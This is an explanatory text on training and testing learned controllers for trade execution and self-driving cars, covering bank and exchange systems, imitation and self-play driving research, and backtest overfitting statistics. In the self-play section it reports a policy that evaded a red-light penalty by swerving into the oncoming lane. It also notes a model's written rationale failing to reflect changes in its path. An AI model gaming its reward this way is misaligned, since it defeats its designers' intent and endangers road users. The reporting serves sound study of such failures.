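Even a perfect simulation of last year's market could be a poor guide to next year's. Traders use "regime" to mean a period when conditions such as volatility, spreads and the mix of participants stay fairly similar. A new regime is a distribution shift for a controller trained in the old one.

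Inputs can also become misleading. Cheridito and Weiss divide the volume at each price by its long-run average, which helps the network learn. If normal volume later halved, these inputs would make every ordinary order book look unusually thin to the controller until somebody updated the average.

Crises are even harder to train for because there are so few examples. Nevmyvaka and colleagues got about 45,000 two-minute episodes from a year of data. A crash lasting half an hour would supply 15 of them. Even if each of those 15 sales cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one, together they would account for only about 3 percent of the year's total cost. Training to minimize average cost would therefore favor a change that made ordinary sales 1 percent cheaper and crash sales 25 percent more expensive. A risk term in the objective, like the one in Almgren and Chriss's formula, would help, but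 the controller would still have few crashes to learn from.

Developers can show the controller those 15 episodes more often, but they all come from one crash, so the controller may learn details that the next crash won't share. Developers can also simulate crises, but the controller then practices only on the kinds they thought of. Cheridito and Weiss's strategic trader is a mild example of planned variety. A single controller learned to handle both rising and falling markets using recent orders, but it had trained on each kind many thousands of times.

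Frequent retraining on recent data helps a trading controller adapt to gradual change. But it can also make the controller worse at handling a crisis, because after a long calm period the training data may not contain one.

### Learned controllers in real markets

The public cases are too few to show how common learned controllers are. Firms have commercial reasons to announce a launch but much less reason to publish failures or the share of orders a controller handles. Some of the work is still research. Huang's *Reinforcement Learning For Trade Execution*, for example, describes simulation experiments at Quantitative Brokers, which executes trades for clients.

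The controllers in this section also differ from trading agents based on language models. Developers train a language model mainly to predict text, and an agent built on one can read news or company reports and propose a trade. Aldridge describes such agents searching for, negotiating over and paying for goods and services. Developers train an execution controller for one job and reward it directly for doing that job well.

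JPMorgan's LOXM was an early, widely publicised execution controller. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), citing the Financial Times, reported that the bank had tested LOXM in Europe and planned to use it worldwide. Bank executives said it had learned from billions of past and simulated trades. They said they had restricted its trading while it learned and kept it within the bank's general risk controls.

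Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock* (2018) reports more detail from a conference appearance by Vaslav Glukhov, who led quantitative research for JPMorgan's electronic trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. LOXM decided how much to offer, at what price and for how long. His team trained it by simulating its orders, their execution and their market impact, then rewarding good results. He called LOXM good at very specific tasks but was cautious about the future of deep learning in electronic trading. One difficulty was explaining the machine's behaviour to clients and regulators, who would not accept that it had simply learned to act that way. Neither article gives performance figures that an outsider could check.

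JPMorgan launched a related model for currency trading in April 2019, called Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution, or DNA. In The Trade's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms*, the bank's Chi Nzelu said DNA used simulated data to choose an order placement and execution style, and reinforcement learning to assess individual placement choices. DNA also combined the bank's existing currency algorithms into one strategy.

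JPMorgan later withdrew DNA. Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* that the bank blamed complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that were easier to explain to clients. This suggests that a bank may give up a complex model for reasons that a simulated comparison of trading costs would not reveal, though it is not evidence that DNA traded badly.

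The Canadian bank RBC offers a learned execution platform called Aiden. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the bank's trading and AI research arms built it with deep reinforcement learning. Its first algorithm targeted the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades over a period, weighted by trade size. In 2022 RBC added Aiden Arrival, which targets the price when the order arrives.

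Beating the market's average price and matching the arrival price, which is the price when the order arrives, are different objectives. Suppose a share falls from an arrival price of $50.00 during a sale, the market's average price is $49.88 and the controller sells at $49.90. It has beaten the market average by two cents but missed the arrival price by ten. Only measuring against the arrival price counts the 12-cent gap between that price and the market average as a cost.

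RBC also claims that Aiden learns from experience and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. A policy with a fixed network also adjusts its actions, because it receives new observations at every step, so the claim doesn't establish whether Aiden's network changes during live trading. Like JPMorgan, RBC had to consider how to explain its system's actions, and Markets Media's *RBC to Expand AI Based Electronic Trading Platform* reported plans for a portal that would do this for clients in real time. Risk.net's *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reported that Aiden was already trading shares and that RBC planned to apply the same technology to currencies and interest-rate products.

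Nasdaq has described its learned controller in much more detail, because it needed the regulator's permission to change its rules. The controller sets the holding period for an existing order type, the Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO), but does not place orders itself. An M-ELO is a hidden order priced halfway between the best bid and the best ask, and it cannot trade until the holding period has passed. The holding period is meant to protect patient investors from trading just before the price moves against them. Nasdaq set it at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

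The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) approved a version called Dynamic M-ELO and reprinted Nasdaq's account of it. Every 30 seconds, the controller reviews 142 kinds of data for each share, then keeps the holding period the same or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds in either direction. Nasdaq considered updating the holding period with every order but judged that too difficult at the speeds its exchange needs. In normal conditions the holding period stays between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. The controller tends to lengthen it when prices are more volatile and shorten it when there are signs of stability.

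Nasdaq trained the controller in a simulation based on the first quarter of 2022, using 380 of the 6,257 shares that traded through M-ELOs. Those 380 accounted for about two-thirds of the volume. The objective combined a higher fill rate (more orders trade) with lower mark-outs, which measure how far prices move against traders after a trade. Nasdaq retrains the controller every week outside trading hours and uses the new version only if it expects an improvement. If quotes become extremely unstable over three seconds, a separate mechanism raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds.

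Nasdaq reported that, in simulation, Dynamic M-ELO achieved a combined improvement of 31.7 percent over the fixed 10-millisecond wait. That figure is the sum of a 20.3 percent rise in fill rates and an 11.4 percent fall in mark-outs. Besides adjusting the wait, Dynamic M-ELO makes it at least four times shorter in normal conditions, which could raise fill rates without any learning. Comparing Dynamic M-ELO with the best fixed wait below 2.5 milliseconds would better measure what the learned controller adds.

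## Training a driving controller

Most developers of driving controllers start with recordings of people driving, then improve the controller in simulation, where crashes injure no one. The evidence on how well this works comes from research papers, nearly all of which report tests in simulators. Companies with cars on the road describe their designs but publish few training results that outsiders can check.

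### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats each recorded moment as a separate training example and raises the probability that the network gives to the human driver's action. But on the road, every action changes the next scene, so small errors compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how costly this can be. Suppose a controller makes T decisions on a drive, and each decision costs between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the scenes an expert would meet, it departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. A theorem from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell limits how much worse than the expert it can do:

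extra cost ≤ ε × T²

With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the controller makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive (0.001 × 100). In the worst case, a mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets everything afterwards wrong, leading to as many as 100 errors, so the limit is 10 (0.1 × 100). Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit.

The limit can be much lower if the controller has learned from corrections in scenes it reached itself:

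extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

In this formula, ε is the error rate in the controller's own scenes, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, the limit is 0.1, a hundredth of the first one. The value of u is small when the expert can recover quickly, for example from a drift within the lane. After a mistake that nobody could recover from, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, u can be as large as T, which makes the second limit no better than the first. Both formulas describe worst cases, so they show how fast errors can grow but do not predict the number of crashes.

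Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) for collecting these corrections. Developers first train a controller on the expert's drives. They then let the controller drive, ask the expert for the right action in each scene it reaches, and retrain it with those answers added to the data. They repeat this many times. DAgger beat earlier methods in a racing video game. It is harder to use on a real road, because an unfinished controller has to do the driving and the expert has to choose steering angles without feeling the car respond.

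In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found that behavioural cloning could not handle complex driving, even with 30 million examples and other software to process the sensor data. To get examples of trouble without letting a car drift into it, they then altered the recorded drives so that some led to a collision or off the road, and added training penalties for those outcomes. The resulting model drove a real car.

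### Copying the wrong cue

More recordings may not fix causal confusion, in which a controller relies on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard lamp that lights whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking better than the sight of a pedestrian does, so the network may learn to brake when the lamp is on. It would match the recordings almost perfectly, but when controlling the car itself, it might never start to brake, because the lamp comes on only after braking has begun.

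De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They saw signs of it in natural imitation tasks but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones.

The driver's previous action is harder to hide from a controller than a lamp is. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this common form of the problem. A controller that receives several recent images can infer what the car was just doing, and drivers mostly repeat their last action. At ten decisions a second, a 30-second wait at a red light provides 300 examples, and in 299 of them the right action is the same as the one before. A controller that always repeats its last action would be right in 99.7 percent of these examples, but it would never start the car moving again.

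Some remedies change what the network attends to during training. OREO randomly hides whole objects in the image so that the network can't depend on any single one. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look, and reports better results from combining these records with OREO.

Copying can also fail because the recordings don't show which of several plausible actions people would prefer. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, describe copying the expert as an incomplete or badly specified objective. In one example, a traffic model trained on recordings goes too close to a pedestrian, but it yields after further training on rankings of its outputs. The example doesn't show how often the extra training helps.

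### Adding rewards in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the simulator moves the car according to the controller's action, presents the resulting scene and calculates a reward, many times a second. The controller therefore trains on scenes that its own actions led to, as in DAgger, but without an expert to correct it. If the reward includes progress, the controller can also learn not to keep copying its last action, which would leave the car stuck at the lights.

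Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation in an early large-scale study from Waymo and Google. Their training raised

expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the human driver's actions

where λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward only penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the recordings supplied the rest of what counts as normal driving. In familiar scenes, both terms guide the controller. In unfamiliar ones, the recordings offer little help and the reward dominates.

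The researchers split data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove it in simulation. The table shows results after training on the most difficult 10 percent of segments. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road, and progress is the distance the car covered compared with the distance the human driver covered.

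| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

The second method, MGAIL, trains the controller to make its whole simulated drives resemble human ones. The combined controller failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL on the hardest segments, but slightly more often across all segments. It also covered less distance and so met fewer hazards, which means caution may explain part of its better safety record. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe.

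The simulation was only partly closed-loop. The controller drove its own car, but other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined controller by cause. In 15 of them, a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was not where the human driver had been in the recording. A real driver might have braked, so some of these failures may be due more to the simulator than to the controller.

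### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In self-play, the controller being trained controls every road user, which avoids the need for replayed traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training a controller this way at Apple, with a simulator called Gigaflow and no human driving data. Up to 150 simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians shared each world, and eight GPUs ran 38,400 worlds at once. The eight base maps had only 136 km of road in total, but the simulator stretched, sheared and flipped them for variety. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

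One network with six million parameters controlled every simulated road user. It was rewarded for reaching a destination and penalised for collisions, running red lights, harsh acceleration and other faults. Each road user had its own random weights for these rewards and penalties, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. When controlling a road user, the network received that user's weights but not those of the others, so it had to learn to cope with their unpredictable behaviour.

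Most driving is uneventful, so much of this experience is of little use for training. On an empty straight road, the critic network predicts the result well, so the advantage (the gap between the result and that prediction) is close to zero. The researchers discarded samples with a small advantage, up to 80 percent of the total, to concentrate training on moments when an action turned out better or worse than expected.

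The finished policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios built from real recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Of the rest, 78 were already under way when the scenario began, and 104 were caused by the simulated traffic and could not be avoided. Another group might have classified some cases differently, but the breakdown suggests that the benchmark is becoming less useful for distinguishing between very good controllers.

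The study's best-known result is that its policy averaged 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. This came from a separate trial in which copies of the policy controlled all the traffic. For that trial, the researchers also reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and set every copy to put safety first. For reference, they give an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the two figures aren't comparable because human drivers meet careless strangers, bad weather and things they fail to see. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly instead of having to find them in camera images, and it never drove a real car.

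A smaller group had much less success. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use one. On the main set of routes in the CARLA simulator, the policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Gigaflow policy. These scores don't show that the Gigaflow result fails to replicate, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 and 630 simulated years of driving. The Tartu policies also had no practice on CARLA's maps, while the Gigaflow policy had trained on altered versions of them.

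The training simulator represented traffic lights as coloured lines across the lane entering a junction and penalised the policy for crossing a red one. One policy learned to pull into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA counts violations differently from the training simulator.

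The policy also hadn't learned which road has priority. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 percent of the encounters. Hiding the line changed which car yielded in only one encounter. Copies of the same policy had learned to avoid each other in a way human drivers wouldn't expect, and the reward gave them no incentive to follow the traffic code.

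*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. To reduce it, the paper adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely according to a separate model trained on human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds human data to self-play, using at most 50,000 of the half-million nine-second scenarios in a Waymo dataset.

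*SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move under the same mechanical rules as its cars, and instead trains each type of road user with its own rules and rewards. It also describes TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to a vision network so that the controller can work from images.

### Waymo's shared model

Waymo combines several of these methods. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, in which one part quickly combines camera, laser and radar data, while a slower part processes camera images and helps with unusual situations. Both feed a third part, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and produces paths for the car.

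The parts exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training and that engineers can't read directly. Training can therefore use errors in the final output to adjust the whole network. The model also produces structured outputs that people can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road.

Engineers adapt this model into three large "teacher" models: a Driver, a Simulator that creates test scenes, and a Critic that searches driving records for poor behaviour, from safety problems to uncomfortable braking. This Critic differs from the critic network in reinforcement learning, which only predicts rewards. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" network is trained to reproduce a teacher's outputs.

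Waymo trains its controller in two loops. In the first, the Driver practises in the Simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. In the second, the Critic flags poor driving by real driverless cars. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them and tests the result in simulation before release. This resembles DAgger, since the corrections apply to situations that the controller reached itself. These corrections are more important now that Waymo has far more recordings from its driverless cars than from human drivers, because copying the driverless recordings unchanged would also copy the controller's faults.

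Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." But the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same Foundation Model. If that model misrepresents some kind of scene, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may portray it wrongly and the Critic may miss both errors. Human review and rider reports, which Waymo also uses, are therefore important as separate sources of evidence. Waymo has not published how many faults the Critic misses.

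### One network or several parts

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing simpler designs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* describes them as developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Their first argument is that hand-made interfaces between modules leave out information, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder before she crosses.

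Another argument for learning from human drivers is that it may capture values that are hard to write as rules. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the company had once preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult," according to Understanding AI. A driver passing a cyclist, for example, weighs the cyclist's comfort against the delay to traffic behind and the risk of crossing the centre line. People make this judgement constantly, and recordings of their driving may convey it better than a formula.

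Wayve also argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. A system that depends less on hand-made rules or detailed local maps should need less preparation for a new city. Supporters of such designs point to the history of AI, in which simple methods with more data and computing power have often outperformed carefully engineered ones.

Waymo partly agrees. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, which it trains end to end, but it objects to using a single network with no separate checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems fall short of Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has not published the tests behind that statement. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, given its long head start.

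The rival designs may be more alike than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system," which the company has barely explained. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that developers had not yet agreed whether the best design has one component or a few.

The choice between Waymo's design and a single network affects what engineers can inspect. With Waymo's design, they can compare the list of detected objects with what was there. If the car hit a cyclist, they can check whether the system missed the cyclist or detected the cyclist but chose a bad path. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because the path also depends on the embeddings, and a correct object list does not prove that the world decoder used it. With a single network, engineers can most easily inspect the final path, and they avoid mistaking a good score on one module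 for good driving. But when the path is bad, they have fewer clues to the cause. Developers can also train a single network to report objects, but again, those reports may not influence the path.

Nobody appears to have published an independent, like-for-like comparison of these companies' systems. Such a comparison would be difficult because the companies also differ in sensors, maps and operating domains. Tesla relies on cameras, whereas Waymo adds lasers, radar and detailed maps, so a difference in crash rates wouldn't show which architecture was better. Academic surveys don't provide one either. Guan and colleagues, for example, left out company systems that were described in too little technical detail to compare.

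### Language models in the car

The slower part of Waymo's Foundation Model is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and usually answers in text. Developers first train such models on large amounts of general material, so the models may recognise things that are rare in driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around.

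According to Waymo, language models respond too slowly to control a car in real time and, by themselves, judge space poorly. EMMA, a Waymo research system, used a version of Google's Gemini to turn camera images into a driving path. Waymo's researchers reported that it also reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing power, according to Understanding AI. In Waymo's current cars, the language model therefore advises a faster system.

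A model that describes a hazard correctly doesn't necessarily steer the car away from it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between description and steering. They kept the network of an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, fixed. A separate vision-language model listed facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance before the car had to stop.

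The researchers used the facts in two ways. In one, a hand-written check removed any proposed path that contradicted them, such as a path through a red light. In the other, learned components used the facts to help choose or generate the path. The table shows scores out of 100 on a difficult simulated benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Use of the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts |
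|---|---|---|
| Hand-written check, model's facts | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Hand-written check, exact facts | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Learned component that re-ranks paths | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Learned component that generates paths | 40.8 | 39.4 |

Removing the facts changed the re-ranking component's choice in more than a third of scenes, so the facts influenced it. But its choices agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time, and its score didn't improve. Both learned components scored below the original planner even without the facts, so a better design might use the information well.

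The hand-written check helped, but perhaps not because of the facts it used. For comparison, Jain and colleagues changed the path in the same scenes without consulting any facts, by taking the planner's next choice. The fact check beat this by 2.0 points, but the difference could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2). With exact facts from maps and labels, the advantage was 3.6 points and clearly above zero. The language model's own facts were often wrong. It missed about a third of red lights in real images, and the stated reason could be confirmed in the simulator for only 40 percent of the changes the check made.

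Two parts that used no language, a learned path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, improved the planner more, raising its score from 41.2 to 51.8. Adding a limit based on the language model's estimate of free distance raised the score by only another 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the score on an easier benchmark by 2.0 points.

The experiment covered one planner and one family of language models, in simulation, and the language model was separate from the planner. Waymo trains its language model together with the rest of the network, so the result doesn't directly apply to Waymo's system. But training reasoning and action together doesn't guarantee that they match. Jain and colleagues cite another 2026 study of Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia model that produces a written rationale along with its path. Small changes to the camera image could alter the path enough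 to cause a collision without changing the rationale, so an engineer who read only the rationale would have had no warning.

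## Testing a trading controller before release

Developers usually test a trading controller first with a backtest, a trial on past market data. A good result is weak evidence because developers usually try many versions and keep the best, and part of that version's score usually comes from luck that won't recur. The evidence for this comes from statistical theory and academic studies of historical data. Much of the recent research concerns programs that choose what to buy, not controllers that execute trades.

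### The best of many worthless strategies

Researchers often score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 6 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 12 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year has a standard deviation of about 1, so luck alone often produces a respectable score.

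Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how good the luckiest of N independent, worthless strategies should look after y years of data:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] / √y

Here γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expression in square brackets is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53.

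| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio expected, one year of data | Best ratio expected, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

The same effect applies to execution controllers, where every change to the network, the reward or the random starting point adds another trial. Suppose developers test 100 new versions on 5,000 past orders, and none is really better than the current controller. If the cost of a single order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points, each version's average cost has a standard error of 0.71 basis points (50/√5,000). The best of the 100 would appear to save about 1.8 basis points, or 2.53 standard errors. The false saving would be smaller in practice, because testing the versions on the same orders makes their results correlated.

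Developers often hold back some data for a final test. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) explains why this may not be enough. Developers generally remember how markets behaved in the held-back period, which can influence their designs. The method also doesn't account for how many versions they tried. If a team runs 100 versions on the held-back data and reports the best, that version may have done well by chance.

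### Correcting for the size of the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that compares a strategy's score with what luck alone would produce:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g × S + (k − 1) × S² / 4)]

S is the measured Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. S₀, the threshold S is compared with, is the bracketed part of the earlier formula times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. The terms g (skewness) and k (kurtosis) lower the result for strategies prone to large losses or to extreme returns in either direction. Φ converts the result into a probability, and researchers usually require at least 0.95.

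Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied this to a search in which the language model GPT-4.1 composed strategies for trading large US companies' shares. After 102 recorded trials, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for 2017–2021, against a bar of 1.21. The gap of 0.48, multiplied by √5 for the five years, is about 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated ratio of 0.86, so the strategy failed. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7 percent in total, while holding the shares returned 40.8 percent.

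A deflated ratio of 0.86 means that a strategy whose true ratio was exactly 1.21 would score below 1.69 about 86 percent of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has an 86 percent chance of working. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this kind of confusion among five common errors.

The correction also depends on a truthful record of the search, and even a complete record can mislead. In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay found that about 100 recorded trials behaved like only six to eight independent ones. Near-copies can also lower the bar, because they bunch the scores together and S₀ shrinks with the spread. If a developer adds 50 strategies with exactly average scores to a record of 100, the bar falls by about 14 percent even though the search has grown. Gençay proposes either setting a minimum for the spread or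 never letting the bar fall during a search.

The probability of backtest overfitting is used for a different check, whether choosing the version with the best past performance helps at all. Bailey and colleagues divide the profit records of every version into, for example, 16 consecutive blocks. They find the best version on eight of the blocks and see where it ranks on the other eight. There are 12,870 ways to split the blocks, and the probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half on the other eight. If past performance were no guide, the probability would be about 50 percent. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5 percent.

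This check compares the versions only with one another, so a low probability does not mean the winner makes money. In Gençay's search, the probability was 1 percent because the winning strategy still ranked above a group that mostly lost money, even after its profits had nearly vanished. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) adds that the test halves overlap heavily, so thousands of splits provide much less evidence than thousands of separate tests.

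### Keeping the future out of the test

None of these corrections can detect a controller that receives information from the future. Gençay deliberately included a strategy with access to the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a perfect deflated ratio of 1.00, and it did even better in the later period because that period's data had the same leak.

Real leaks are usually less obvious. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives the example of a headline published five minutes after the market closes. A trader could act on it only at the next opening, but a backtest that sorts news by date may let the controller trade at that day's close. Input scaling can also leak information about future volumes to the controller if developers divide each volume by an average over the whole data set.

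The standard protection is walk-forward testing. Developers might train on January to June and test on July, then train on February to July and test on August. They also need a gap between the training and test periods. If each training example includes the price change over the next five days, the examples from the last five days of June contain July prices, and developers should remove them, a step called purging.

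Walk-forward testing follows the order of real use but covers only one historical sequence of markets, a limitation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) criticises. Purged cross-validation uses more of the data by testing each block in turn and training on the others. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), for example, removes five days on each side of the test block from the training data. But some tests then use a model trained on later data. Combinatorial versions test many sets of blocks and produce a range of results.

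*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a comparison in which combinatorial cross-validation limited overfitting better than walk-forward testing, but notes that walk-forward testing is still the industry standard. Developers can use cross-validation to choose between designs, since it makes good use of limited data, and then run a walk-forward test on the chosen design, since that is closer to what will happen after release.

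### From simulation to the exchange

Traders in a recording can't respond to the controller's orders, so the next stage is a simulation with market impact. The simulation can reveal a controller whose trading costs look low only because its large orders don't move the recorded price, or one that profits by manipulating simulated traders. Reactions that the simulator's designers left out remain untested.

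In *RL-Exec*, Duflot and Robineau (2025) trained a controller to sell bitcoin, using order books from January 2020, and tested it on order books from February. Their simulator lowered the price after each sale, then let it gradually recover. The controller beat two simple selling schedules by 2 to 3 basis points on half-hour sales and by about 23 on two-hour sales. But the test used the same price-impact formula as the training, so it could not show whether the formula was right. A stronger test would vary the size of the impact and the speed of recovery, and include values worse than any in training.

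Testers can also use a simulated market where they know the best strategy. For a seller who ignores risk, selling in equal slices is optimal under the standard Almgren–Chriss assumptions, as *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) explains. If a controller consistently beats equal slices in such a market, it is probably exploiting an error in the simulator. Running the controller in a second simulator may expose other errors, since *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) found that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting software.

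Next, testers run stress tests. They replay extreme days and make them worse, for example by removing most of the buy orders from the book. They also corrupt the data feed by freezing prices, duplicating or reordering messages, or showing the best bid above the best ask. If the feed freezes at $50.00 while the market falls to $49.00, a selling controller may keep its order at $50.01 until the deadline forces it to sell. When a feed freezes, the controller should usually stop trading and alert someone. Stress tests can reveal failures only under the faults and crises that testers thought to include.

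Testers should not average stress results with ordinary days, because thousands of small savings can hide one ruinous failure. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) has a suitable rule for its walk-forward tests: a strategy fails if its result in any one period is catastrophic, however well it does in the rest.

The firm then connects the software to the exchange's test system for conformance testing. This checks whether the exchange accepts the software's messages and whether the software handles rejected orders, partial trades and lost connections. It can show, for example, that the software resends an order when it misses the confirmation. It provides almost no evidence about whether the controller makes good decisions, because the other orders on the test system don't come from people trying to make money.

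After that, the controller runs on live data without sending orders, which is often called shadow trading. Future prices and news can't leak into the test because they don't exist yet. Shadow trading can also reveal slow decisions and live data that differs from the cleaned-up historical version. But nobody can know for certain whether an unsent order would have traded, or how the market would have responded. A controller that relies on its orders' place in the queue, like Cheridito and Weiss's, is especially hard to judge this way.

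### How many orders a live trial needs

The last stage is a small trial with real orders. The firm randomly assigns each incoming parent order to the new controller or the existing one, then compares the average costs. This is the only stage that includes real trades and the market's reactions to them, but the results are very noisy because the price can move much more during a sale than any controller could save.

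If single-order costs have a standard deviation of σ and each group (or arm) has n orders, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). The t-statistic is the measured saving divided by that standard error, and a value of about 2 is the usual minimum for treating a saving as real. For a true saving of d, the number of orders needed is

n = 2 × (t × σ / d)²

With t = 2, σ = 50 basis points and d = 1 basis point, each arm needs 2 × 100², or 20,000 orders. A desk that handles 200 parent orders a day would take 200 trading days, or most of a year, to fill both arms. Detecting a saving of 5 basis points would take only 800 orders per arm.

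Even 20,000 orders may not be enough, because an expected t-statistic of 2 means that about half of such trials would fall short of 2 by chance, even though the saving is real. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the firm would need about 39,000 orders per arm. Orders on the same day also provide less information than the formula assumes, because they are partly exposed to the same price movements. Subtracting the movement of the wider market from each order's cost removes some of the noise. If this halved the standard deviation, the firm would need about 9,800 orders per arm for the same 80 percent chance.

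A trial of this size still provides little evidence about rare crises. Suppose a crisis day occurs once in every 1,000 trading days, or about once in four years. A 200-day trial then has an 82 percent chance of including none. If it does include one, each arm gets about 100 crisis orders, all from the same crisis. Suppose also that the new controller saves 1 basis point on ordinary days but costs an extra 1,000 basis points (10 percent of the order's value) on crisis days. Its true average saving is roughly zero, yet most trials would include no crisis and would show a saving of about 1 basis point.

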